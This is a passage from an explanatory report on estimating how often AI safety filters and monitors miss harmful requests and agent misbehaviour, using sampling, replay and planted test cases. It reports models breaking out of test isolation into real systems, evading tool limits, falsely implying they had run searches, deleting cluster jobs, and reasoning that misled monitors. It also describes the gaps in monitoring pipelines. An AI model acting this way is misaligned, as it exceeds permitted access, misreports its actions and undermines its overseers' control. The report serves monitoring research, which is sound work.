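where C is the number of views and s is a risk score from the company's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the draw, and the small constant ε gives even the safest-looking item some chance. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the system divides each result by the item's draw probability. An operator auditing requests could leave out C, since each request counts once.

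When Pinterest set ν and γ both to 1, its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many rule-breaking items as when it sampled by views alone. The paper gives daily budgets of 10,000 to 100,000 labels for three policy areas, enough to detect changes of about 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average.

Putting more emphasis on risk when choosing items to label helps only up to a point. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the rules, and drew 10,000 for labelling. Raising γ, which sets the emphasis on risk, from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%, but reduced the effective sample size to 8% of the number of labels. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few low-scoring items had very large weights.

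A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When the researchers severely degraded the score in their simulation, the interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine risk-based sampling with fixed quotas. Their method has four steps:

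1. Divide the cases into groups, using simple features or the model's predictions.
2. Give each group a share of the labels in proportion to its size.
3. Within each group, draw cases with a probability that depends on a score, such as the model's uncertainty.
4. Weight the labelled cases to undo the uneven draw, then average the groups' results according to their size.

The quotas prevent an unlucky draw from leaving a whole group with too few labels. The method sets each group's quota in proportion to its size because the best split isn't known in advance. Calculating that split, as in the example above, requires knowing how common errors are in each group, which can only be learned by labelling cases.

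The researchers measured efficiency as the mean squared error of plain random sampling divided by that of the method under test, so a value of 2 means the same precision from about half the labels. The best result they highlight was 8.97, with 100 labels and a handwritten-digit classifier that was wrong about 1% of the time. On breast cancer data with 50 labels, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling (0.92), but adding quotas raised the efficiency to 1.65. On a smaller set of digits, however, adding quotas lowered it from 3.44 to 2.20.

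These gains may not carry over to safety layers. The lowest error rate in the six data sets was 0.44%, about four times the share of harmful requests in the example's unflagged traffic. More importantly, a harmful request often gets past both layers because both gave it a low score. If the operator uses those same scores to choose what to label, the audit will concentrate on requests that scored just below the threshold and seldom include those that scored far below it. A score from a different kind of model, perhaps a slower one run only on stored traffic, would probably work better.

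### Enriched samples can still be too small

When planning their study, Mohl and colleagues calculated that about 100 confirmed flaws would be enough for a useful estimate of a scanner's sensitivity. With that many, if the scanner's true sensitivity were 85%, the lower end of the confidence interval would be about 78%. If 10% of transcripts contained a flaw, finding 100 flaws would mean reading about 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts. At the example's rate of 1 in 990, it would mean reading all 99,100 unflagged requests.

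To save effort, the team aimed to label 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark (a standard set of tasks). This produced 62 confirmed flaws of one type, but only 20, 19 and 10 of the other three. The small counts made the estimates imprecise. For example, one scanner caught an estimated 74% of failures in the agents' tools, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

The human reviewers could also see the scanners' verdicts on these transcripts. That may have influenced their labels and made the scanners look more accurate than they were. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends hiding the scanner's output from reviewers where possible and reviewing a sample of cases that the scanner did not flag.

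### Wrong labels

So far the labels have been correct. Real labellers make mistakes, and when harm is rare, the mistakes that matter most are false positives.

Let θ be the true share of harmful cases, r the labeller's sensitivity, and f the share of harmless cases that the labeller wrongly calls harmful. The measured share is then

θ_measured = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Dobi and colleagues give an example in which the true share of harmful cases is θ = 0.1% and the labeller's false-positive rate is f = 0.1%. Even if the labeller catches every harmful case, about half of the cases it calls harmful are harmless, so the measured share is about double the true share. A labeller that had no false positives but missed 10% of harmful cases would make the measured share only 10% too low.

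The unflagged traffic in the running example is almost exactly this case. Suppose a language model labels all 99,100 unflagged requests, catches 90% of the harmful ones, and wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful. That gives 90 real misses and 99 false ones, so the joint miss rate appears to be 189/1,089, or 17%, when it is really 10%.

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

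θ = (θ_measured − f)/(r − f).

Here the measured share is 0.191%. Subtracting 0.1% and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.101%, or 100 harmful requests, which is correct.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of f. Suppose the operator had tested the labeller on 10,000 requests known to be harmless, and it had wrongly marked ten as harmful. The estimate of f would be 0.1%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points either way. The corrected number of harmful requests could then be anywhere from about 30 to 170, even though the model had labelled every request.

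Checking the positives is usually more practical. A person can reread 189 requests in a day or so and discard the 99 false ones, leaving a count of 90, which is only 10% too low. At Pinterest, when the measured share jumps enough to trigger an alert, staff rerun the labelling on the same items and send the positives that most affect the estimate to experts. The company normally publishes the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards. It applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the labeller's bias nears the size of change the system is meant to detect.

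The labeller's error rates may also differ between easy and hard cases. A test set of clear examples will make the labeller look better than it is on borderline requests. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate r and f on a random part of the daily sample that people also label.

False positives from the labeller can also distort the results of pass-through. If the labeller marks a harmless released request as harmful, and the monitor had correctly let it through, the request counts as a miss. One such error changes the count from 4 misses in 40 to 5 in 41, which raises the estimated miss rate on blocked requests from 10% to 12%.

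### A flag rate of zero

The Rogan–Gladen correction does not work for a check that never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language-model judge scored each conversation, and an automatic gate passed or failed it. The gate passed all 100 simulated conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

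When the measured share is zero, the correction becomes −f/(r − f). This is zero or negative whatever the true share is, as long as the check is more likely to flag a conversation with a defect than a sound one. The rule of three would also mislead here. If none of 100 conversations is flagged, it gives an upper limit of about 3% on how often the gate flags conversations, not on how often they contain defects.

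The cause was that the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and ignored the judge's scores. In one set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed none of the 220. Anyone who saw only the gate's results would have concluded that the agent worked perfectly.

Even when a check flags some cases, its flag rate can be far below the true defect rate if its sensitivity is low. For example, if a check catches a fifth of defective conversations, never raises a false alarm and flags 10% of all conversations, then half of all conversations are defective. Zhang and colleagues present such figures as rough illustrations because they didn't measure the gate's false alarms and they estimated sensitivity by counting types of defect rather than conversations.

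Their human labels were imperfect too. Two people independently reviewed 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and they disagreed on eight. In seven of those eight, one reviewer had missed a real defect. An audit that relies on a single reader will tend to undercount defects, so the operator should have several people label at least part of the sample.

### Anthropic's searches for rare incidents

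Anthropic has searched for rare failures in more transcripts than people could audit by hand. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, it discovered that the scan had left out a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

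A larger sample of the 141,000 would not have helped, because the fourth incident wasn't among them. The rule of three and every other calculation above apply only to the traffic the operator samples from.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and sent 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four is encouraging but is weak evidence about sensitivity, because a search that misses half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

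Claude never reviewed the other 472 million transcripts. If someone labelled a random 10,000 of them and found no incidents, the rule of three would still allow for up to about 140,000 incidents in the full set. The first stage may well miss far fewer than that, since an attack on an outside system should usually leave a web address in the transcript. But this inference is based on how the search works, and it would be very hard to confirm by random sampling.

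The reviewing model can also miss the most serious cases. Anthropic found that monitors reading a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the incident the company considered most concerning, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model's reasoning had led the monitors to treat the environment as simulated.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports milder behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local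 police department that it might have information about a homicide.

Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the four break-ins, so they don't contradict the result of the September search. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier check that looked through recent internal evaluations for escapes from test environments and for faulty isolation. The check found faulty isolation, but no case in which a model broke out of Anthropic's own sandbox tooling to reach outside systems. Neither the search nor the check puts an upper limit on how often a model submits a form that it shouldn't.

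## How can blocked cases be tested without causing harm?

The obvious objection to randomized pass-through is that the operator deliberately lets dangerous requests past a working safeguard. In the running example, releasing 5% of blocked requests sends about 40 harmful ones to the monitor. The monitor stops 36 and misses 4, so 104 harmful requests get through instead of 100, and the joint miss rate rises from 10% to 10.4%.

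The operator tried to stop the 100 requests but chose to release the other 4 to learn the monitor's real miss rate. A victim or a court may well care about that difference, even if 4 more may seem a small increase. Whether the release is justified also depends heavily on what the requests ask for. A cardholder can dispute a fraudulent payment and get the money back, but nobody can recall working instructions for a nerve agent, and no gain in precision justifies sending them to a stranger.

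### Setting a harm budget

Manapat suggested setting aside a monthly sum for deliberate fraud losses. A safety team's equivalent would be a limit on the number of extra harmful requests it lets through. Such a limit is hard to keep to, because the number that get through when blocked requests are released depends on the miss rate the team is trying to measure.

Suppose the limit is 4 extra harmful requests per 100,000. Releasing 5% of blocked requests to the monitor would send it about 40 harmful ones per 100,000, so it could miss no more than 10% of them. A cautious operator would therefore start at 0.5%, which releases about 4 harmful requests per 100,000 and on average stays within the limit even if the monitor misses them all. After a million requests, the operator will have released about 40 harmful ones to the monitor. If it missed 4, its miss rate on harmful blocked requests is probably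 below 23%, and the operator can raise the release rate to about 2.2%.

Releasing requests slowly protects against an unexpectedly high miss rate, but it doesn't reduce the number of misses expected from a given sample. Releasing 40 requests results in about 4 misses at any speed, and releasing the 160 needed to halve the standard error results in about 16.

A simple count also treats all harmful requests as equally bad. Suppose one of the 40 could do 1,000 times as much damage as each of the others. If the monitor misses 10% of both kinds, the expected damage is 100 units from that one request and 3.9 from the other 39. Refusing to release requests of the worst kind would remove 96% of the expected damage but leave 20 of the 800 blocked harmful requests unmeasured, so the range for the full-traffic miss rate would be 2 percentage points wide. This is worthwhile if the operator can recognise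 the worst requests from the prompt. In practice, the operator would probably have to exclude whole topics, such as biology, and accept a wider range.

Live release of blocked cases is defensible only when the question can't be answered with a safer test, and it is easiest to defend when the possible harm is small and reversible, as with spam.

### Shadow running

Shadow running lets an operator try a new monitor on live traffic without its mistakes affecting anyone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends shadow running for safety-critical systems after offline tests and simulation, and before a limited release.

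Shadow running is good at exposing false alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a check on an AI agent in production that looks for signs of fabricated content, including repeated descriptive sentences. On its first live run, the check wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately repeated. The developers fixed the rule the same day, before the check could act on its results, and it then ran for 26 days without flagging anything. This suggests that the check now raises few false alarms, but it is little evidence of how often the check misses fabricated content.

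Shadow running also doesn't reveal blocked cases if the filter in front keeps blocking. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" that reports what a check finds and takes no action. An operator could put the response checks in this mode, but they would still see no answers to blocked prompts, because Bedrock discards those answers. Putting the prompt check in detect mode would supply the answers, but it would also switch the filter off for real users and let through every prompt it would have blocked.

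The month-long shadow run of Constitutional Classifiers++ may also have missed requests that other safeguards had already blocked. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether the traffic included them.

### Replaying blocked prompts

Evaluators can run a monitor that reads prompts on stored copies of the blocked prompts without releasing any responses. This gives the monitor's miss rate across all logged requests, including the blocked ones, but it can't show what users would have written next if the filter had let them continue.

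When a filter blocks a prompt, the model never answers it, so monitors that read responses have nothing to judge. The operator can copy the blocked prompt, with the conversation before it, to an isolated system and let the model answer there. The later monitors judge the answer, someone labels it, and the operator deletes it without delivering it to the user. The operator can then estimate each monitor's miss rate on first replies across all traffic, including blocked prompts.

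Because the answers never leave the isolated system, the operator can replay all 800 harmful requests instead of releasing 40. If those 800 are typical of future traffic, the standard error on blocked requests is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for the release. But the replay creates a collection of dangerous answers that the operator must guard until it deletes them. Generating some material, such as sexual images of children, may be a crime even on an isolated system.

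The closest large-scale example comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply from each and had a different model write a new one. They wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release, so they measured the model's behaviour rather than how often a monitor failed to catch it.

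Williams and colleagues left out employees, business and API customers, Temporary Chats, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They don't list blocked conversations among these exclusions, but they also don't say that they included any. Anyone adapting the method to test a monitor would have to sample blocked conversations explicitly.

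In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues' typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Their worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the live one, rather than to changes in what users asked.

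An isolated test of a monitor could go wrong the same way, for instance if the model lacked a tool that it has in production. The operator can check for this by also replaying requests that the filter passed. In the running example, the monitor missed 100 of the 200 harmful requests that passed the filter in live use, so it should miss about half of them in isolation too. If it misses far fewer, the operator shouldn't trust the test's result on blocked requests either.

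A model might also recognise the replay as a test and refuse to answer, leaving the monitor nothing to catch. The evidence on this is encouraging. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each group of conventional evaluations.

The operator should choose the prompts to replay at random. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult conversations that earlier models handled badly, but warns that error rates on it don't represent average traffic. In 13 cases where the real frequency of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half, replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change 12 times, and replaying the difficult set did so 7 times.

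Williams and colleagues regenerated only one reply per conversation, and found in early experiments that simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. That may not hold for blocked requests, because someone who wants a harmful answer can work toward it over several messages, adjusting each to the previous reply.

Outside researchers have no access to blocked prompts. OpenAI repeated the exercise on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and the forecasts were less accurate but still informative. But people volunteered those conversations, so the collection probably includes few of the sensitive requests that a filter blocks.

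### Running blocked actions in a simulated environment

Agents are harder to test safely because their actions can do damage even if no one reads their replies. If the filter blocks a command to delete branches on a shared server, the operator can run the command on a copy of the server to see how the later monitors react, without deleting the real branches.

Williams and colleagues built such copies for about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the coding agent Codex. Another language model played the part of the agent's tools and made up plausible results for each command. To make the results realistic, the researchers gave it:

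- the record of the original run
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

A GPT-5.4 model then compared pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and judged which was real. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

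Blocked actions will probably be harder to simulate convincingly. The record of the original run helps when the new run resembles it, but the real agent did something else after the block, so the record doesn't show what the blocked command would have returned. The operator would rely more on the copied code and the database.

This kind of simulated test can estimate the full-traffic miss rate of a monitor that checks actions, including actions the agent takes after the blocked one. It doesn't reproduce real side effects. A simulated server can report that it deleted the branches, but no colleague will notice and complain, and no outside company will respond to a simulated intrusion.

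Isolation can also fail, as it did when Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Such a failure matters more when an operator replays blocked actions, because the operator has deliberately chosen some of the most dangerous ones. Even read-only network access can be unsafe, because a request for a web page can carry stolen data in its address.

### Holding replies for review

A more realistic design releases a random share of blocked requests, as ordinary pass-through does, but holds each reply until a person has checked it. In the running example, reviewers read the replies to the 4 harmful requests that the monitor misses and to any harmless requests that were released. If they catch 3 of the 4 harmful replies, 1 extra harmful reply gets out instead of 4.

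Users who receive a reply can continue the conversation, so this design can estimate the full-traffic miss rate over several turns. It can also estimate the joint miss rate of the monitor and the reviewers without the filter. But a person who waits an hour for a chatbot's answer may leave, or may guess that someone is checking and behave differently. The design works better for slow jobs, such as tasks an agent runs overnight.

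Reviewers will also probably catch more in a small batch of suspicious cases, with nobody waiting, than they would in a busy queue, so the test would overstate how much they normally catch. Anthropic's paid testers, for instance, caught fewer dangerous commands the longer a session went on. For a fair measure, an operator can mix the held cases into the ordinary queue unmarked, then have a second person check every approval before the reply goes out.

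### Randomizing by account

If a test delivers replies to users, the operator has to choose whether to randomize by request or by account. If each request has a 5% chance of release, a user who submits a blocked prompt 14 times has about an even chance of getting at least one attempt past the filter, since 1 − 0.95¹⁴ is 0.51. If the operator randomly selects 5% of accounts and releases everything those accounts send, the user's chance stays at 5% however often they try.

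The monitor still checks whatever the filter lets through, so the two ways of randomizing differ less in actual harm. Suppose the monitor has a 10% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 14 attempts gets past both layers is then 6.8% if the operator randomizes by request and 3.9% if it randomizes by account. However, an attacker who learns that persistence works has more reason to keep trying, and further attempts raise the risk faster when the operator randomizes by request.

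The account has to be hard to replace. Microsoft warns that web users can clear the cookies that identify them and land in the other group on their next visit. Someone who opens 14 accounts is also back to even odds, so the operator might tie the draw to a verified phone number or a payment card.

Selecting accounts at random instead of individual requests makes the estimate less precise, because requests from the same person are often alike. If the 800 blocked harmful requests come from 100 accounts that send eight each, releasing 5% of accounts would include only about five of those 100.

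Withholding a protection from a control group also concentrates the risk on particular people. TikTok changed its algorithm to stop repeatedly showing users videos on harmful subjects, but withheld the change from a control group. Reddick (2026) reports in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* that the group made up about 10% of users and included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. TikTok's internal review found that the protection had not taken effect on his account "by design".

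Carville and Mekelburg (2026), in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*, put the group at about 15 million people in the United States. They say TikTok wanted to know whether the change reduced time spent on the platform. New York's attorney general has added the experiment to a lawsuit against the company. TikTok confirms that some users in its tests keep the original version, but denies that this makes the platform less safe for them. The internal review recommended cutting the group to below 1% of users, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026).

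Removing a person's protection for a safety test would put them in the same danger as removing it to measure engagement, even though the motive is better. Releasing self-harm requests by account could leave one vulnerable user exposed for the whole test. Any live release should exclude these requests, as well as accounts that may belong to children. The operator can use isolated replay for them instead.

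### Users who adapt and cases that affect each other

Blocking a request changes what the user writes next. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that users escalate or stop interacting when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word. The log of blocked requests therefore includes some that users wrote only because the filter blocked an earlier one.

Suppose 300 of the 800 blocked harmful requests are retries, and the monitor would miss 55 of them and 25 of the 500 first attempts. Its miss rate on blocked requests is still 10%, but on first attempts it is only 5%. The 5% is more relevant to an operator who wants to know what would happen without the filter, because many of the retries would not have been sent. Replay can separate the two groups if the log links each request to an account. It can't show what users would have done after their first attempt was answered or stopped by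 the monitor.

Cases in one account can also affect cases in another, which statisticians call spillover. A user who gets a harmful answer may post the prompt online, and people whose accounts are not in the release may copy it, so the test changes the comparison group's traffic. Assigning everyone in a company or shared workspace to the same group prevents some spillover, but it doesn't stop users from posting prompts online.

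Spillover can also occur inside the operator's own team. If released cases fill the review queue, reviewers have less time for other cases, and the miss rate may rise on traffic outside the test.

### Privacy limits on replay

Replay works only on conversations that the operator may keep and use. Evaluators can't assume that the users Williams and colleagues left out are similar to the rest, because people with something to hide have a reason to choose a temporary chat or a service that stores nothing. If 200 of the 800 blocked harmful requests came from such users, the range for the full-traffic miss rate would still be 20 percentage points wide after a perfect replay of the other 600.

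If its agreements allow, an operator could run the replay immediately, save the monitor's verdict and discard the text. No person could then label the case, so a model would have to label it before the text was discarded, and the model's errors would be hard to check.

Removing personal details before storage helps protect privacy, and OpenAI did this automatically before its replays, but for some requests it also removes the evidence of harm. A question about where a named woman parks her car may be part of a stalking attempt, but without her name and the earlier messages about her, a labeller may see only a question about parking.

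## What do planted test cases show about the whole pipeline?

An operator that can't keep users' conversations can still write its own harmful cases, insert them into the pipeline and record which layers catch them. Other industries have long used planted cases. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that US airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples.

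The operator knows the label of a planted case because it wrote the case. It can write as many cases as it needs instead of searching the unflagged traffic for them. No user receives the result, and the operator can give the case to any layer, including a monitor behind a filter or a reviewer at the end of the pipeline. But a planted request that gets through may still produce a dangerous answer, and someone has to remove a planted flaw from a program before anyone runs it.

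### One layer or the whole pipeline

Suppose the operator in the running example plants 100 requests that are perfectly representative of the 1,000 harmful ones. If the operator sends them straight to the monitor, it misses 18, so the full-traffic miss rate is 18%. If the operator sends them through the whole pipeline, the filter blocks 80 and the monitor misses 10 of the remaining 20. The joint miss rate is then 10% and the after-filter miss rate is 50%, though the second figure is based on only 20 requests and has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

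Sending the same 100 requests both ways fills in every cell of the table. Both tests are needed because the direct test doesn't show that the filter would have stopped 8 of the 18 requests the monitor missed, and the test from the start doesn't show how the monitor would have handled the 80 requests the filter blocked.

The monitor's catch rate in a direct test can be higher or lower than the whole pipeline's, depending on how the operator connects the layers. Under blocking, the pipeline catches 90% of the planted requests, while the monitor alone catches 82%. If the operator connected the same two layers by escalation and acted only when both flagged a request, the pipeline would catch only the 72 requests that both recognise, and the monitor's 82% would overstate the pipeline's catch rate.

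A direct test also can't detect a layer that somebody has switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that disabled both the blocking of biological content and the record of what the classifier would have flagged. This lasted from May 2025 until April 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse. The classifier could have passed a direct test throughout this period. A planted request sent through a contractor's account would have received an answer and left no flag, which could have exposed the fault immediately.

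### How two companies test the monitoring of their own agents

AI companies use planted cases to check their monitoring of the AI agents that work inside the company. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines this practice. In offline monitoring, a model reads the transcript of an agent's work after the agent has acted and flags anything suspicious for people to examine. OpenAI and Anthropic, the only companies GovAI knew to have published anything on the subject, both use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take.

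GovAI concluded that outsiders could not judge from the published results how well either system works. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged the planted transcripts, but later filters can discard a flag before any person sees it, and Anthropic had not reported how many transcripts survived them. GovAI recommends that companies:

1. report what share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment
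2. report what share of planted transcripts the pipeline sends to human review
3. report what share of those the reviewers then escalate
4. report the time between an attack and its detection
5. make the planted attacks similar to the attacks a real model might attempt, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise

One small published test relates to the second recommendation. In an April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that a second stage discards 95% of what one of its monitors flags. To test that stage, staff inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and four remained after the second stage. With only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share that survives is 38% to 96%. An earlier version of the monitor had flagged four of the same five transcripts and the current version flagged all five, so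 either stage could have dropped the missing one.

Anthropic did not run this test on the second stage behind its other monitor. It also updates the filters regularly without measuring how many more harmful transcripts they discard after each update. Rerunning a fixed set of planted transcripts after every update would measure this with little effort.

In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The first monitor flagged both, but the pipeline passed neither on to a researcher. Anthropic thinks the likely reason is that the second stage focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. A test of the first monitor alone would count both as caught.

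Giving a transcript directly to a monitor also skips the sampling step, which determines whether the monitor reads it at all. According to Anthropic's update, one monitor reads 25% of the exchanges in which an agent on a common internal platform takes an action, but only 0.2% of most other traffic that involves tools. If an agent takes ten harmful steps and the system samples each one independently, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one at the higher rate and a 2% chance at the lower. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the cyber incidents behind a rise in Anthropic's misalignment risk rating all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

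### What the companies have published since

The companies have done best on the recommendation about coverage. Anthropic had already published its sampling rates, and it later extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

There are also some figures on delay. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research quote Anthropic as saying that people almost always review a transcript within a week of its creation. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

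As of November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test of the human reviewers at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people review about 50. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 report that it had not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review steps that come after the monitors. OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

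One proposal is to plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all of a company's agent activity and report the share that gets past both monitors and people. The nearest published result is Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who missed most of the planted commands. But the testers stood in for ordinary users, and a trained safety reviewer with a summary of the case might do much better.

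Outsiders have tested the automated part of the pipeline. METR lists three-week exercises against Anthropic's internal monitoring, published in March 2026, and OpenAI's, published in October. Both found new vulnerabilities. Such exercises help find weaknesses to fix, but they can't be used to estimate the miss rate on ordinary traffic, because the testers deliberately look for whatever gets past the monitoring.

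### OpenAI's monitor and its employees' reports

Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports on the internal monitor that OpenAI described in March 2026. Built with GPT-5.4 Thinking, it reviews each coding session, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, within 30 minutes of the session's end. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from custom or local set-ups, goes unmonitored. In its first five months, the monitor raised the 1,000 or so moderate-severity alerts mentioned earlier, but no real conversation triggered the highest level, which covers behaviour such as coherent scheming.

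Those are counts of alerts, so they leave out anything the monitor missed. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure the false-negative rate on open-ended real traffic and will need more targeted tests to do so. The monitor performed perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI says this test is easier for the monitor than real deployments.

OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others that nobody had reported. This does not establish a miss rate of zero, because employees can report only what they notice. GovAI observes that the result means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

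The running example shows how such a benchmark can mislead. Suppose again that 640 of the harmful requests are too blatant for either layer to miss, and that people report only cases from this group. The monitor will have flagged every reported case, for a perfect score, even though it misses 18% of all harmful requests. More reports of the same kind would make that score look more convincing, but they would still include none of the requests the monitor misses.

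People tend to notice an agent's misbehaviour when it breaks something. In the blogger's account of Anthropic's report, an agent deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive cluster, outside the reach of the offline monitoring, and people found out only because of the deletion. Colleagues would be much less likely to notice an agent that quietly weakened a safety test.

The number of reports matters too. Even if employees reported a random sample of incidents, 30 reports with no misses would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 10%. Reports are better for showing that the monitor has a gap than for ruling one out, because a single report of an incident it failed to flag would prove the gap exists.

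### Do planted cases resemble real ones?

Whoever writes the planted cases chooses what to include, and that choice can change the result a great deal. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged 96% of the transcripts from an established test of covert sabotage, but only 72% of a set in which a model had written the reasoning of a misaligned agent. In some of the misses, the agent had considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Neither figure shows how often the monitor would miss real misbehaviour, because nobody knows which set real misbehaviour would resemble.

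Anthropic's current monitor for prompts and responses flagged all of the synthetic transcripts that showed dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of seven real internal transcripts that staff had selected because the agent was reckless or created a security risk. Seven cases are too few to show that the monitor performs differently on real transcripts. People had also already noticed the behaviour in these cases, so the monitor might do worse on subtler ones.

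Models may also recognise planted cases, as GPT-5.2 did with conventional evaluations. This matters most when the operator needs a live agent to misbehave. A finished transcript already contains the harmful action, but the monitor might recognise the transcript as artificial and read it more suspiciously than usual.

People also react to tests, and Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate real detection for both reasons. The operator should therefore plant few cases and leave them unmarked. Five planted cases a week would make up a tenth of a queue of 50, which may be enough to keep reviewers unusually alert.

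Evaluators can make planted cases more realistic by starting from real records. Apollo Research inserted failures of varying severity into real agents' trajectories to test Claude Code's auto mode and a similar reviewer for OpenAI's Codex. The surrounding work is authentic, but each inserted failure still reflects what its author thought a failure would look like.

The operator can check whether planted requests resemble real ones, without releasing anything, by comparing how often the filter blocks each kind. In the running example, the filter blocks 80% of real harmful requests. If it blocks 97% of the planted ones, they are too blatant. Equal rates would be encouraging, but the two sets could still differ in some way that affects only the monitor.

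A small pass-through sample tests whether the monitor misses planted requests as often as real blocked ones. Suppose the filter blocks 400 planted requests and the monitor, given them directly, misses 8, or 2%. The operator then lets 5% of real blocked requests through to the monitor, including 40 harmful ones, and the monitor misses 4 of those. If its true miss rate on such requests were 2%, it would miss four or more out of 40 less than 1% of the time, so the planted requests are almost certainly too easy. If the monitor had instead missed 6% of the planted requests, four or more misses among the 40 would not have been surprising, since the same miss rate would produce that result about 22% of the time. A sample of 40 can therefore reveal badly unrealistic planted requests but not moderately unrealistic ones.

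The planted results are still useful after failing this check. The operator can use their 2% miss rate as the prediction in the doubly robust estimate. That rate predicts 16 misses among the 800 blocked requests and 0.8 among the 40 that were released, which actually had 4. Multiplying the difference of 3.2 by 20 adds 64 misses, bringing the estimate to the correct total of 80. If the operator can replay requests on an isolated system, that can supply the same correction without releasing anything to users.

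For offline monitoring of internal agents, the equivalent of pass-through is sending human reviewers a random sample of the flags the second stage would have discarded. This adds no risk, because the agent has already acted. If Anthropic's reviewers read 50 such flags a week for a year, or 2,600 in total, and found nothing serious, the upper bound on the share of discarded flags that are serious would be about 0.12%. At nearly 100,000 discarded flags a week, that could still mean more than 100 serious cases a week.
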